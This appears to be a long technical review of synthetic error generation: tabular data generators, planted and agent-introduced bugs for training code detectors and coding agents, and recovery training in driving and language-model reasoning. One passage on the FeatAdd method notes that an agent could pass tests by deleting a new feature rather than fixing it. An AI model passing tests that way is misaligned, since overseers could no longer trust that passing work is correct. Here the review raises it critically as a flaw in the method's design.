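| Typo | Replaces a letter with one from a bordering key | Leeds → Lerds |
| Wrong unit | Rescales a number with a function that the user supplies | 1.82 (metres) → 182 |
| Category swap | Replaces a label with another from the same column | Leeds → York |
| Permutation | Reorders the parts of a value | 2026-10-07 → 07-10-2026 |
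| Extraneous text | Adds characters around the value | 40000 → 40000 EUR |
| Mojibake | Writes text in one character encoding and reads it in another | Müller → MÃ¼ller |

The library generates mojibake with a small process simulation, running the same conversion that garbles text in real systems. Its typo generator is cruder than MulTypo. It treats all adjacent keys as equally likely and by default misspells every tenth word in a chosen cell, with at least one typo per cell.

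The outlier type needs care. It moves values above the mean up and values below it down, by

push = c · |upper boundary − mean|,

and then adds some noise. The boundary is the upper edge of the interquartile range, the middle half of the data, and c is 1 by default. In the salary table that edge is at 90,000, so the push is 20,000, and a salary of 100,000 becomes about 120,000. This is less than F really earns. Half of all correct values lie outside the interquartile range anyway, so an experimenter who wants obvious outliers has to raise c.

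Even eleven types leave gaps. An error model in tab_err alters cells in one column, so it can't add a duplicate record, for example.

### How the mechanism affects cleaning

The published code for calgo-lab's *Towards Realistic Error Models for Tabular Data* uses tab_err to test existing data-cleaning systems. It makes several faulty versions of HOSP, a standard test table, and cleans them with HoloClean. It repeats this with four other tables and three cleaning methods, and measures how the errors affect machine-learning models that use the data.

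Chandler and colleagues report results for each mechanism from a cleaner that trains one model per column to predict a cell from the rest of its row. For every cell, the model produces a set of plausible values that should contain the correct one at least 99.9% of the time. The cleaner flags any value outside this set and replaces it with the model's best guess. The table gives median results in per cent.

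| | ECAR | EAR | ENAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty cells flagged | 64.9 | 65.0 | 64.6 |
| Correct cells flagged | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Improvement in a later prediction task after cleaning | 0.7 | 3.5 | 2.9 |

The error mechanism made almost no difference to detection, but cleaning improved predictions four to five times as much when errors depended on the data as when they occurred completely at random. Testing only with random errors would therefore make cleaning seem hardly worthwhile.

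The difference may arise because errors that depend on the data damage predictions more, or because the cleaner's repairs matter more in the cells those errors affect. These figures aren't enough to tell which, because that would require prediction scores from before the errors were added, with the errors present, and after the repair.

The cleaner also flagged about 0.7% of correct cells, seven times the 0.1% that its confidence level allows. That limit is guaranteed only when the rest of the row resembles the clean data used to train the models. An error in one cell can therefore make a correct neighbour look wrong, which probably explains much of the excess. In a table where only 1% of cells are faulty, false alarms at this rate would make up about half of all flagged cells.

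### Rule-based errors in BART

The best-known earlier generator is BART, which Arocena, Glavic and colleagues published in 2015. BART starts from rules that a clean table obeys. A functional dependency requires rows that match in one column to match in another. For example, two addresses with the same postcode must be in the same city. A denial constraint forbids a combination of values, such as a leaving date before a joining date.

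BART then changes cells so that the table breaks these rules. Changing "Leeds" to "York" in one of two rows with the same postcode creates a conflict that a program can find. The user sets the percentage of errors, can require that the errors be detectable with the rules, and gets an estimate of how hard the table will be to repair.

This guarantee helps check that a rule-based cleaner works as designed. It also makes the test easier for such cleaners than real data, where errors often break no written rule. In the salary table, a salary of 4,000 would go undetected unless someone had set a minimum.

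In *Towards Practical Benchmarking of Data Cleaning Techniques*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) also object to the form of BART's errors. In a table of films, BART's random edits turned "Forrest Gump" into "Forrest GumX" and "142 min" into "142 mix". They argue that BART can't imitate habits such as writing "Not available" in a column of flight arrival times, although they acknowledge that it is also designed to produce missing values.

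### Learning errors from dirty tables with TableEG

Liu and colleagues built TableEG, a learned generator of errors in tables. Its pairs of faulty and corrected examples came from 12 real tables on subjects including beer and academic references. The smallest table lists 286 universities, and the largest has 150,000 credit records. Error rates range from 0.01% in sensor readings to 34.2% in company records. The errors include missing survey answers, misplaced author names and inconsistent company names.

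Liu and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama 3.1 on examples with three parts: an instruction, an extract from a table and the desired answer. In the generation task, the model receives clean rows and has to name a cell, a type of error and the wrong value to put in that cell. In the detection and correction tasks, it receives faulty rows and has to find or repair the error. Other tasks, such as swapping columns and matching headers to their contents, teach it how tables are laid out. They don't report a version trained on generation alone, so it is unclear how much the other tasks help with generation.

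To add errors to a new table, the user sets the error rate and the proportions of four broad types: missing values, outliers, rule violations and formatting errors. The program repeatedly gives the model a random extract, because a whole table would be too long, and prompts it for an error of a particular type. The program rejects the answer if the model picks a cell that already has an error or leaves the value unchanged. In the table of films, TableEG replaced "Forrest Gump" with "The Truman Show", and "142 min" with "521 min".

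### How closely TableEG's errors match real ones

Liu and colleagues' first similarity measure compares the changes that generated and real errors make to correct values. It represents the correct and wrong values as lists of numbers and subtracts one from the other to get the change. For each generated error, it finds the 20 real errors with the most similar correct values and scores how closely the best match among their changes resembles the generated change. TableEG averaged 77.8%, against 49.4% for BART and 50.5% for GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning. Its lead was smaller on tables that were not in its training data.

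This measure favours TableEG, because the lists of numbers come from TableEG's own hidden layers, which training had adapted to these kinds of errors. Using an independent model would have been fairer. Scores also rise with the number of real errors considered. Liu and colleagues attribute this to reduced randomness, but the best match among the nearest 20 can't be worse than the best among the nearest five. The printed algorithm also subtracts the similarity from 1 before taking the highest value, which would reward poor matches, though this is presumably a mistake in the write-up.

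A second measure compares how the errors spread over the columns. If p(c) is the share of real errors in column c and q(c) the share of generated ones, the score is the average over all columns of

min(p(c), q(c)) / max(p(c), q(c)).

If two columns each contain half of the real errors, and a generator puts 80% of its errors in one and 20% in the other, the score is the average of 0.5/0.8 and 0.2/0.5, or 0.51. Liu and colleagues also report the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Shi and colleagues used to fit Typoist to groups of people. The table shows both, multiplied by 100.

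| | TableEG | BART | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights, column score (higher is better) | 82.3 | 34.7 | 44.7 |
| Flights, divergence (lower is better) | 8.0 | 42.0 | 20.4 |
| Beers, column score | 40.4 | 16.0 | 5.0 |
| Beers, divergence | 28.8 | 55.9 | 60.8 |

TableEG is clearly ahead, but it had trained on 90% of the labelled errors from both tables. BART puts errors where its user's rules apply, so its result also depends on how Liu and colleagues set it up. The column score gives 0 to any column with no real or generated errors, because Liu and colleagues add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If the example above had a third column that was clean in both versions, its score would drop from 0.51 to 0.34. Even a perfect copy would score well below 100 on a table with many error-free columns, which may be one reason all three generators did worse on Beers.

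### Whether detectors rank the same

Liu and colleagues ran three error detectors on two versions of each of four tables, one with real errors and one with errors generated by TableEG. Raha uses machine learning to combine many detection methods, while Holistic and Horizon detect rule violations. The results table lists F1 on generated errors first, then on real errors.

| Data | Raha | Holistic | Horizon |
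|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 0.88 / 0.81 | 0.53 / 0.59 | 0.18 / 0.30 |
| Films | 0.87 / 0.92 | 0.10 / 0.09 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Companies | 0.96 / 0.84 | 0.03 / 0.01 | 0.31 / 0.25 |
| Marketing | 0.59 / 0.36 | did not finish | 0.06 / 0.08 |

On every table, the detectors rank in the same order on the generated errors as on the real ones. This includes the company data, where Holistic and Horizon change places. Matching that change is a harder test than keeping Raha first, because Raha leads by so much that almost any generator would probably have done that. Liu and colleagues did not run the detectors on BART's errors, so the experiment doesn't show that learning from real errors was necessary to preserve the order.

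Scores on generated and real errors agree less well than Liu and colleagues claim. On the marketing data, Raha's precision was 0.74 on generated errors and 0.43 on real ones. On the company data, Horizon found 83% of the generated errors but only 36% of the real ones. One of the published scores is also wrong. Raha's precision of 0.90 and recall of 0.94 on real flight errors imply an F1 of about 0.92, not the published 0.81, and Liu and colleagues' weighting by error type can't explain the difference.

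TableEG had trained on all four tables, so it may have reproduced errors it had memorized from them. In that case, the agreement would be weaker on a company's own data.

### Inferring the mechanism with MechDetect

An analyst may want to know which mechanism produced the errors in an existing table. This could help to trace the cause, since errors that depend on the office suggest a different fault from errors that depend on the salary. *MechDetect* (Jung, Chandler and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm for identifying the mechanism. The algorithm needs the clean values and the error mask, and it trains three versions of a classifier to predict which cells in one column are faulty.

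1. The "complete" version uses every column of the clean table.
2. The "shuffled" version uses the same columns, but with the mask in random order, so there is nothing to learn.
3. The "excluded" version leaves out the column that contains the errors.

Each version produces ten scores, one for each tenth of the data, held back in turn for testing. Each score is an AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random faulty row above a random correct one, so guessing gives 0.5.

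If the complete version does no better than the shuffled one, MechDetect reports ECAR. If it does better, MechDetect compares it with the excluded version. If leaving out the column makes the predictions worse, the value itself must carry information about the errors, and MechDetect reports ENAR. Otherwise, it reports EAR. Each comparison uses a statistical test with a significance threshold of α/2, because there are two comparisons.

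If the salary example had many more rows, a classifier could predict the Leeds errors from the office alone, so leaving out the salaries would not make those predictions worse. But it would predict the errors in six-figure salaries much less accurately without the salaries.

Jung and colleagues tested this on 101 tables, using tab_err to blank between 10% and 90% of a column. MechDetect identified the right mechanism 89.1% of the time on average. Chandler and colleagues later tried other types of error, such as wrong units, outliers and typos. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The first two rows are approximate medians for missing values, and in the first row, half of the column was blank.

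| Test | ECAR | EAR | ENAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values, clean table available | 95 | 100 | 86 |
| Missing values, only the faulty table | 0 | 65 | 100 |
| Other errors in numeric columns | 94.2 | 99.0 | 73.3 |
| Other errors in categorical columns | 93.0 | 99.8 | 70.8 |

ENAR is the hardest to recognize with clean data, because other columns often contain much the same information as the column with the errors. Suppose the salary table also listed job titles, and only the people with six-figure salaries were directors. The title would then predict the errors just as well as the salary does, and MechDetect would report EAR even though the length of the salary caused the errors.

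Without clean data, the method fails for missing values. The column given to the classifier includes the blanks, so it learns that blank cells are faulty, and the errors always seem to depend on the data. The 100% score for ENAR is therefore not evidence that the method works, since a program that always answered "ENAR" would get the same score.

Jung and colleagues write that this limitation doesn't apply to other types of error, which seems too optimistic. A height of 182 among values near 1.8 is almost as easy to spot as a blank, though a subtler error, such as a plausible but wrong category, might not be.

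The need for clean values seriously restricts MechDetect's use in practice. The method needs the missing incomes to test whether people with high incomes leave the income question blank. An analyst might get these for a sample, for example from tax records, and then apply the method to that sample.

It also needs the mask, so someone has to find the errors first. If an imperfect detector produces the mask, the mask records only the errors the detector found. A detector that finds only extreme values would make errors appear to depend on the value, whatever their real mechanism.

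The dependence in these tests was also strong, with AUC often close to 1. Real dependence may be much weaker. For example, if 20% of the salaries in the upper half of the range are wrong and 10% of those in the lower half, even a classifier given these exact rates would have an AUC of only 0.60, which is hard to distinguish from guessing in a small table.

Even a correct answer gives only the category. An analyst can learn from the label "ENAR" that the errors depend on the salary, but not that they begin at 100,000 or that the field is one digit too short. Someone still has to find that rule before putting it into a generator.

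### Control and authenticity

A hand-specified generator such as tab_err is better for finding out why a cleaning method fails. The experimenter can change the mechanism that places the errors and keep everything else fixed, so Chandler and colleagues could attribute the difference in later predictions to where the errors fell. TableEG's users can set the number and types of errors but not which cells contain them, so they can't make that comparison.

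TableEG is better at producing errors that nobody thought to specify, but only if someone has already collected and corrected similar ones. A company with no corrected tables has to rely on what the model learned from other people's data. The marketing results show that even on a table from its training data, TableEG can make a detector look much better than it is on real errors. Checking a few hundred cells by hand is a safer way to estimate how a detector will perform on a particular database than using either generator.

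A small corrected sample could also improve a hand-specified generator. The analyst can count the errors of each type, estimate the error rate, and run MechDetect for a first indication of whether the errors depend on the data. The analyst would still have to use judgement to choose the condition, and a few hundred cells might contain too few errors to settle the choice.

TableEG's authenticity also needs a test of this kind. Liu and colleagues compared the form of its errors, their types and the columns where they fall, but not the rows. A generator that put plausible errors in the right columns but in random rows could do just as well on those measures, yet in the salary example it would miss the difference between a mean of 49,000 and one of 34,000. The tables they used come with corrections, so anyone could run MechDetect on the real and the generated errors to see whether the mechanisms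 agree.

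## Planted and naturally arising bugs in program code

A bug can look like correct code. Python will run a function that uses the wrong variable, just as a spelling checker accepts "a peace of cake". To train detectors for such bugs, researchers plant them in working code.

### Three kinds of planted bug

Each function below is correct as written, and the comment beside it shows what a generator might put in its place.

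```python
def area(width, height):
    return width * height           # wrong variable: width * width

def is_text(value):
    return isinstance(value, str)   # swapped arguments: isinstance(str, value)

def is_adult(age):
    return age >= 18                # changed operator: age > 18
```

*On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) studies these three types in Python. Its generator lists every bug of one type that it could plant in a function and picks one uniformly at random. In `is_adult` it can replace `>=` with any of nine other comparisons. A programmer might easily write `>` by mistake, but hardly anyone would write `age in 18`, which stops the program with an error. The generator in effect uses confusion sets for code, and it produces likely and unlikely mistakes equally often.

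The detector is based on CuBERT, a version of BERT trained on source code. It has to predict whether a function contains a bug, find the wrong code and choose a replacement. The generator's edits provide the right answers for all three tasks.

### Performance on planted and real bugs

He et al. trained a model to detect uses of the wrong variable. As is usual for such detectors, half the training functions were correct and half had planted bugs. The model was nearly perfect on new functions of the same kind. When the researchers replaced the 336 planted bugs in the test with real ones from the history of GitHub projects, precision dropped by 7% and recall by 56%. They then added correct functions until these outnumbered the bugs by 183 to one, and precision fell to 3%.

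The detector missed real bugs because they took forms it hadn't learned to recognize. The extra correct functions couldn't affect recall, but they gave the detector far more chances to raise a false alarm.

### Why the error rate matters

Let π be the share of samples that are faulty, r the recall, and f the share of correct samples that the detector flags by mistake. Then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

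A detector with a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5% has a precision of 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.025), or about 95%, if half the samples are faulty. If one in a thousand is faulty, its precision is 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.04995), or about 2%. In a project with 100,000 functions and 100 bugs, the detector would find 90 of the bugs and flag 4,995 correct functions. A programmer would have to read about 56 warnings for every bug found.

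Wilcox-O'Hearn measured the same effect in text, where the imbalance was much milder than the extreme one in code. The 5% in the example is realistic for code. According to the scores He and colleagues report, a detector trained only on planted bugs found 119 of the 336 real ones and flagged about 5.4% of the correct functions. Its precision was 3.4% on this test, which had 183 correct functions per bug, but would have been 87% on a balanced test.

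### Planted bugs first, then real ones

To correct both problems, He and colleagues trained the detector in two stages. One stage used planted bugs, with about 147,000 correct functions and a faulty copy of each. The other used real bugs, with 626 wrong-variable bugs among 118,888 correct functions. The table compares this method with other ways of using the same data, giving precision and then recall, in per cent, for deciding whether a function has a bug.

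| Training | Wrong variable | Changed operator | Swapped arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs only | 3.4 / 35.4 | 9.7 / 49.1 | 1.3 / 39.8 |
| Real bugs only | 0 / 0 | 47.7 / 25.9 | 0 / 0 |
| Planted and real bugs mixed | 5.7 / 24.1 | 13.0 / 41.6 | 2.0 / 32.9 |
| Planted bugs, then planted bugs at the lower rate | 35.6 / 6.3 | 26.9 / 5.9 | 44.2 / 7.7 |
| Planted bugs, then real bugs at the lower rate | 64.8 / 13.7 | 52.3 / 44.0 | 73.7 / 5.7 |

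When trained without planted bugs, two of the three detectors never flagged anything. A detector can easily learn to do this when "no bug" is the right answer for 99.5% of the training functions. The detectors evidently learned what to look for from the planted bugs.

The fourth row separates the effect of how often bugs occur from the effect of what form they take. Making planted bugs rare in the later stage raised precision on wrong variables tenfold, but the detector flagged so little code that it found only 6.3% of the bugs. Replacing those planted bugs with real ones raised both precision and recall. For changed operators, recall rose from 5.9% to 44.0%.

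Mixing planted and real bugs in training worked badly because the planted bugs outnumbered the real ones by more than 200 to one. Hu and colleagues had a similar result with Chinese spelling, where training on real errors last gave better scores than mixing them with synthetic ones.

Precision and recall at a single setting can mislead, since any detector can become more precise by flagging less code. He and colleagues also compared average precision, which summarizes performance over all possible settings. On wrong variables and changed operators, the two-stage detector scored three to four times as high as the detectors trained on planted or mixed bugs. On swapped arguments it had no clear advantage, so training on real bugs may have done little more for that bug type than make the detector flag less code.

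A more sophisticated bug generator did not remove the need for the later stage. BugLab trains the detector together with a selector that learns which bugs to plant. This changed the form of the planted bugs but not their rate. With a different kind of network, BugLab's bugs raised recall on wrong variables from 36.3% to 50.6%, but precision stayed at about 1%.

### Scanning current projects

Finally, He and colleagues ran the two-stage detectors on more than a thousand current projects and read 100 randomly chosen warnings of each type. Of the wrong-variable warnings, 50 were bugs and 10 were style problems, such as unused variables. One bug was in a function that checks whether an image has to move. The function tests the horizontal distance instead of the vertical one, apparently because someone copied an expression and forgot to change one letter.

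The operator warnings included only 6 bugs. Another 80 concerned style, mostly comparisons that work but break a Python convention. The detector had learned to flag these because programmers had corrected similar lines, and the researchers' extraction rules had counted those corrections as bug fixes. Real training data can therefore contain errors that few users would want reported.

Results were worst for swapped arguments, with 17 bugs, 3 style issues and 80 false alarms. The 73.7% precision on the test set was an uncertain estimate because it was based on only 19 warnings, 14 of them correct.

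Large language models miss far fewer bugs, but tests on planted bugs still overstate their ability. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested twelve models as reviewers of hardware designs, which engineers write as code. On the same designs, the models missed 28 of 504 bugs that other language models had introduced while writing code, but only 9 of 504 planted bugs. They also rejected more than a fifth of the correct designs. If one design in ten were faulty, only about a third of their rejections would be justified.

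Synthetic bugs chosen for their closeness to real ones can be better training material than a larger unfiltered set. *RXSynth* (2026), which presents a collection of Java bugs, reports this finding from work by Alrashedy and colleagues.

### Deliberate bugs for coding agents

Since 2025, synthetic bugs have also served as exercises for coding agents. A coding agent is a language model that can open files, edit them and run programs until it marks a task as finished. Each exercise consists of a project with a bug, a description of the problem and tests that pass only when the agent has fixed the bug.

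In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) produced 50,137 exercises from 128 Python projects for about $1,360. They damaged the code in several ways and kept a change only if it made at least one existing test fail. A language model then wrote the problem description. For each of four methods of damaging the code, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 507 successful repairs by a stronger model, then measured how many real problems it could solve.

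| Method | Median lines changed | Changes that broke a test | Real problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model deliberately adds a bug to a function | 3 | 56.0% | 5.7% |
| A program applies random rules, such as changing an operator | 5 | 40.2% | 8.6% |
| A language model rewrites a function from its heading and description | 24 | 35.0% | 8.8% |
| A language model undoes a past change to the project | 14 | 33.8% | 9.2% |

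Asking openly for a bug was the most reliable way to get one, but those bugs made the worst exercises. The model that rewrote functions was not asked for bugs, so its mistakes were accidental, even though people usually describe SWE-smith as a deliberate method. The random rules resemble He and colleagues' planted operators, yet they worked about as well as the rewrites and the undone changes. The margins of error were between 1.5 and 1.8 points, so only the openly requested bugs clearly made worse exercises than the rest.

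Crude planted bugs are probably less of a problem for training a repair agent than for training a detector. Each exercise states that something is wrong, so the agent never has to judge how rare bugs are. It practises searching a project, reproducing a failure and testing a repair, and much of that work is the same whatever caused the bug.

### Accidental bugs from adding a feature

Programmers often introduce bugs by breaking existing code while adding a feature. Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) based FeatAdd, their bug generator in *BugPilot*, on this process. They asked an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 to choose a new feature for one of the SWE-smith projects and implement it in at least two files without breaking existing functions. If a test that used to pass then failed, they kept the project as an exercise.

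This is process simulation, with the agent acting as the programmer. The number, location and form of the mistakes result from the simulated process rather than from anyone's specification, as in Namysl and colleagues' OCR simulation.

However, the simulation differs from ordinary development in what happens after a test fails. A programmer normally fixes the code before anyone else uses it, while FeatAdd keeps the failing code. The method's diagram even describes telling the agent to continue until the tests fail. FeatAdd therefore samples the errors people make, which, as with typing, differ from the errors they leave behind.

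There is also no correct version of the program to compare with. The faulty program has a feature that the original lacks, so an agent could pass the tests by deleting that feature.

In some of the published examples, the only way to pass the test may be to delete the new feature, or part of it. One agent added a technology category to Faker, a library that generates realistic fake data, and a test failed because it expected the old list of categories. Another test, of colour contrast, failed with a message congratulating the programmer on an improvement. These tests were out of date, and the code may have been fine. Hu and colleagues needed their perplexity filter for much the same reason.

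### How the two kinds of bug differ

For comparison, Sonwane and colleagues also had the agent add bugs deliberately, and they used existing exercises from SWE-smith and from R2E-Gym, which reverses changes made by people. They started with a 32-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on SWE-smith and R2E-Gym and solved 49.9% of real problems. They then trained it on about 1,200 further repairs from one source at a time.

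| Source of bugs | Files changed | Net lines added | Solved by Claude Sonnet 4 | Real problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed human changes | 2.6 | 36.0 | 63.5% | 50.7% |
| SWE-smith | 1.2 | −3.2 | 65.9% | 50.5% |
| Agent, deliberate | 1.3 | 12.4 | 54.6% | 49.9% |
| Agent, accidental (FeatAdd) | 4.2 | 415.9 | 41.4% | 51.9% |

Accidental bugs came with far larger changes. About half of the added lines were documentation, and about half of the files were new. These changes should be compared with the ones that introduce natural bugs, not with typical repairs, which are short and make them look unrealistic. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) traced 212 natural defects back to the changes that had introduced them. Those changes averaged 367 lines in 5.8 files, while the later repairs averaged 50 lines in 1.8 files. By this measure,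 FeatAdd resembles the process that creates bugs quite well.

SWE-smith's bugs were mostly faulty logic, while FeatAdd's were spread over ten categories in roughly the proportions found in human code. *SWE-Lego* (2026) sorted another collection into the same categories and found that logic bugs made up 49.4% of the synthetic exercises and 29.9% of the real ones. Errors in handling unusual inputs made up 5.9% of the synthetic exercises and 16.1% of the real ones.

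The agent's deliberate bugs mostly involved either stale records of a program's state or data that two parts of a program shared by mistake. Both kinds were listed as suggestions in the prompt, so the narrow range may reflect the prompt's wording more than the intention to do harm.

### What training on accidental bugs achieved

The gain from accidental bugs was small. The 1.4-point lead over SWE-smith amounts to seven of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test set of real bug reports. A model with 14 billion parameters got slightly worse after the same extra training, dropping from 41.1% to 40.4%. Reinforcement learning on FeatAdd bugs raised its score to 42.2% and the larger model's to 52.4%.

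The best results, 54.6% and 45.3%, came from training on all the sources together. Sonwane and colleagues don't report results for that mixture without FeatAdd, so it's unclear how much the accidental bugs contributed.

OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified in 2026 after an audit found tests that rejected correct solutions and evidence that some of the problems were in models' training data. All the models in the comparison were scored on the same tests, which limits the harm, but correcting a few tests could easily create or erase a lead of seven problems.

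FeatAdd's exercises were harder for Claude Sonnet 4, but difficulty alone doesn't explain why they might be better for training. Yang and colleagues sorted exercises into four levels of difficulty and found no clear relation between difficulty and later scores, which ranged from 10.8% to 13.6%.

### Learning from reversed repairs

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-at-Scale*, returned to learned generators. They reversed 13,407 real repairs to train a 9-billion-parameter model to turn correct files into faulty ones, much as Kasewa and colleagues had done with learners' sentences. An extended version describes the bug in words, and another model then writes the code.

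Three engineers were shown pairs of bugs, one generated and one real, and chose the one they would be more likely to meet at work. They chose the generated bug in 55.9% of cases for the basic version and 61.2% for the extended one. A perfect imitation would score 50%, so the higher figures don't mean greater realism. The engineers may have chosen the more typical bug in each pair, and real bugs are often untypical.

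In the comparison, FeatAdd's bugs were also more realistic than openly requested ones. This result is informative because Chen and colleagues were promoting a rival to both methods. However, FeatAdd used 2.29 million tokens per exercise, compared with about 17,000 for their basic generator, and often failed to produce a usable bug. The openly requested bugs were repetitive. After 200 attempts per file, 61.7% of the usable ones were distinct, compared with 88.3% for the basic generator.

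These results concern realism, variety and difficulty. They don't show whether an agent trained on reversed repairs gets better at fixing real bugs.

### Whether agents make the same mistakes as people

FeatAdd can produce human-like bugs only to the extent that an agent makes mistakes like a human programmer's. In the closest test of this, Patel and colleagues gave eleven models tasks that people had completed with a defect that went unnoticed for a median of 88 days. In one case, a programmer changed how the testing tool Pytest recognizes isolated Python installations, but overlooked a popular system that lacks the file the new method looks for.

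The models completed 60.7% of the tasks on average, but they also avoided the later defect in only 14.8% of all tasks. So in about three quarters of the tasks they completed, their code failed the tests for a defect that a person had also left in. When told about the defect, they solved 91.2%. Agents and people evidently overlook many of the same things. But a person had gone wrong in every task, so the experiment can't reveal mistakes that only agents make.

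Other evidence suggests that such mistakes exist. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) reports that researchers attribute a substantial proportion of these bugs to hallucination, where a model invents something that doesn't exist. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) finds that five agents used in real projects differ more from one another than from people on several measures of code quality and maintenance. A generator that runs a single model may therefore reproduce that model's habits, just as a learned generator reproduces the habits of the writers it learned from.

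*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports that bug fixes follow changes by agents less often than chance would predict. This is some evidence against the idea that agents cause more bugs than people do, but it doesn't show whether agents' bugs resemble people's.

Collections of natural bugs are also biased, because they contain only bugs that someone noticed and fixed. *PROBE* (2026) compares the bugs that agents find in existing code with those that maintainers later repaired. Although 85% of the agents' findings appeared to be valid, only about 7% matched a repair. Wrong calculations and comparisons made up 18.5% of the agents' findings and 9.9% of the maintainers' repairs. Such easily missed errors may be more common in real code than in any test set built from repairs, including the one that He and colleagues used.

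### Bugs from an agent's own failed repairs

Two recent training methods focus on the agent's own mistakes instead of those of human programmers. *SWE-growth* (2026) trains a bug generator on real repairs and on tasks the agent has just failed, so that new exercises target its weaknesses. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), an agent's failed repair becomes part of the next exercise, and the agent has to fix both the original bug and anything its attempt broke. The method stops after one failed repair per bug to avoid repeating existing exercises. The bugs that the agent introduces are on-policy errors, the kind a language model also faces when it corrects its own reasoning.

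## Teaching a language model to correct its own reasoning errors

A language model solves a multi-step problem by writing one step at a time, each building on the steps before it, so after a wrong step it has to continue from its own mistake. Researchers who train cars to imitate human drivers have faced the same difficulty for decades, and they usually address it with a simple error generator.

### Displaced views in driving

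In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) trained a neural network to steer a car from camera images, using about 72 hours of human driving. Competent drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so such recordings contain few examples of how to return to it. A car trained only on these recordings slowly drifts off the road.

The researchers therefore added images that showed the car too far to one side or at an angle to the road. Two extra cameras behind the windscreen supplied some of these views. A program made the rest by warping the nearest camera's picture as if everything below the horizon were flat ground. For each altered image, the researchers changed the steering command to one that would bring the car back within two seconds. On a typical trip in New Jersey, the network then steered by itself about 98% of the time, not counting lane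 changes and turns onto other roads.

*A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) traces shifted and rotated views to ALVINN, a road-following network from 1989. It also describes adding noise to the driver's commands during recording, so the car starts to drift and the recording includes the recovery.

In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) compared networks trained with and without altered examples, which Bojarski and colleagues had not done. They took recorded paths, moved the midpoint by up to half a metre along each axis, turned the car by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth curve back to the original path. These examples counted a tenth as much as real ones in training, so that the network wouldn't learn to swerve.

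They then simulated 20 approaches to a curve with the car out of position. The network trained only on unaltered driving never recovered. Every network trained with the altered paths recovered at least half the time, and two that also put less weight on imitating the driver recovered every time.

On ordinary recordings, however, the network that never recovered predicted the human driver's path more accurately than the network that drove best. A test on recordings can't reveal the failure to recover, because the network's mistakes don't affect its next input.

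### How mistakes compound

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a mathematical account of this drift. Suppose a learner chooses the wrong action with probability ε in the situations that an expert encounters. In the worst case, its first mistake takes it somewhere unfamiliar, and it gets every later step wrong too. Over T steps, a first mistake at step t then costs T − t + 1 wrong steps. Since the probability of a first mistake at any given step is at most ε, the expected number of wrong steps is at most

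ε · (T + (T − 1) + ... + 1) = ε · T(T + 1)/2 ≤ T²ε.

With ε = 0.001, the worst case is about 4.9 wrong steps in a run of 100 and 18.8 in a run of 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of wrong steps. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the figures would be 0.1 and 0.2.

Now let ε be the error rate in the situations that the learner itself gets into. Ross and colleagues show that the extra cost is then at most u · T · ε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can recover within a few steps, u stays small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. But u can be as large as T if a single mistake ruins everything that follows, and then the advantage disappears.

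Their algorithm, DAgger, collects the necessary examples as follows.

1. Record the expert and train the learner on the recordings.
2. Let the learner act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Have the expert supply the right action for each of them.
4. Add these examples to the earlier ones, retrain the learner on everything, and return to step 2.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a badly steered kart falls off the track. A learner that only imitated the expert's laps did not improve when given more of them, because the laps were nearly all alike. DAgger added one lap to the training data per round, and after 15 rounds its kart never fell off.

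They also tested it on handwriting recognition, which is closer to what a language model does. The program read each word letter by letter, using its previous guess to help with the next one. It got 83.6% of letters right when trained with the correct previous letter as input, and 85.5% when trained with its own guesses as input. The gain was small, but a wrong guess could affect only a small part of the input.

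In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) trained a driver-assistance system on-policy, meaning on situations that the system itself had brought about. Their network drove in a simulator built from real recordings. A second network, which also received images of where the human driver was a few seconds later, supplied the correct way back. The table shows the results in a separate simulator.

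| Training | Settled in the lane | Completed a lane change | Error in predicting the human path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driving only | 5 of 24 | 8 of 20 | 0.361 |
| On-policy, with warped camera images | 24 of 24 | 20 of 20 | 0.369 |
| On-policy, with images from a generative model | 24 of 24 | 19 of 20 | 0.394 |

The worst driver again scored best on recordings. The warped images also caused a problem seen with other error generators. The distortions became more visible the further the simulator moved the camera, and the network learned to steer by them instead of by the road. Goff and colleagues countered this by limiting how much information about each image could reach the part of the network that steers.

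### False steps in worked solutions

In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, David Wu, Shreyas Kapur, Anant Sahai and Stuart Russell tested whether the driving remedy also works for reasoning. They took correct worked solutions, inserted false steps, and followed each with a statement that the step was wrong and then the right step. They hoped that a model trained on these solutions would learn to catch its own errors without reinforcement learning, which is often expensive.

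They cite Goff and colleagues' method as the basis for theirs and describe it as random shifts of the camera. But the shifts in Goff and colleagues' simulator came from the network's own driving. The language-model experiment left out this on-policy part, so it is closer to what Bojarski and Bansal did.

Wu and colleagues trained models on two tasks, multiplying two random four-digit numbers and solving a 4 × 4 Sudoku using only "naked singles", cells where just one number is still possible. The models were Qwen2.5-Math with 1.5 billion parameters, and Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion each. For each task, they fine-tuned one version of each model on correct solutions only and another on a mixture in which 80% of the solutions were correct and 20% had one to four false steps at random places.

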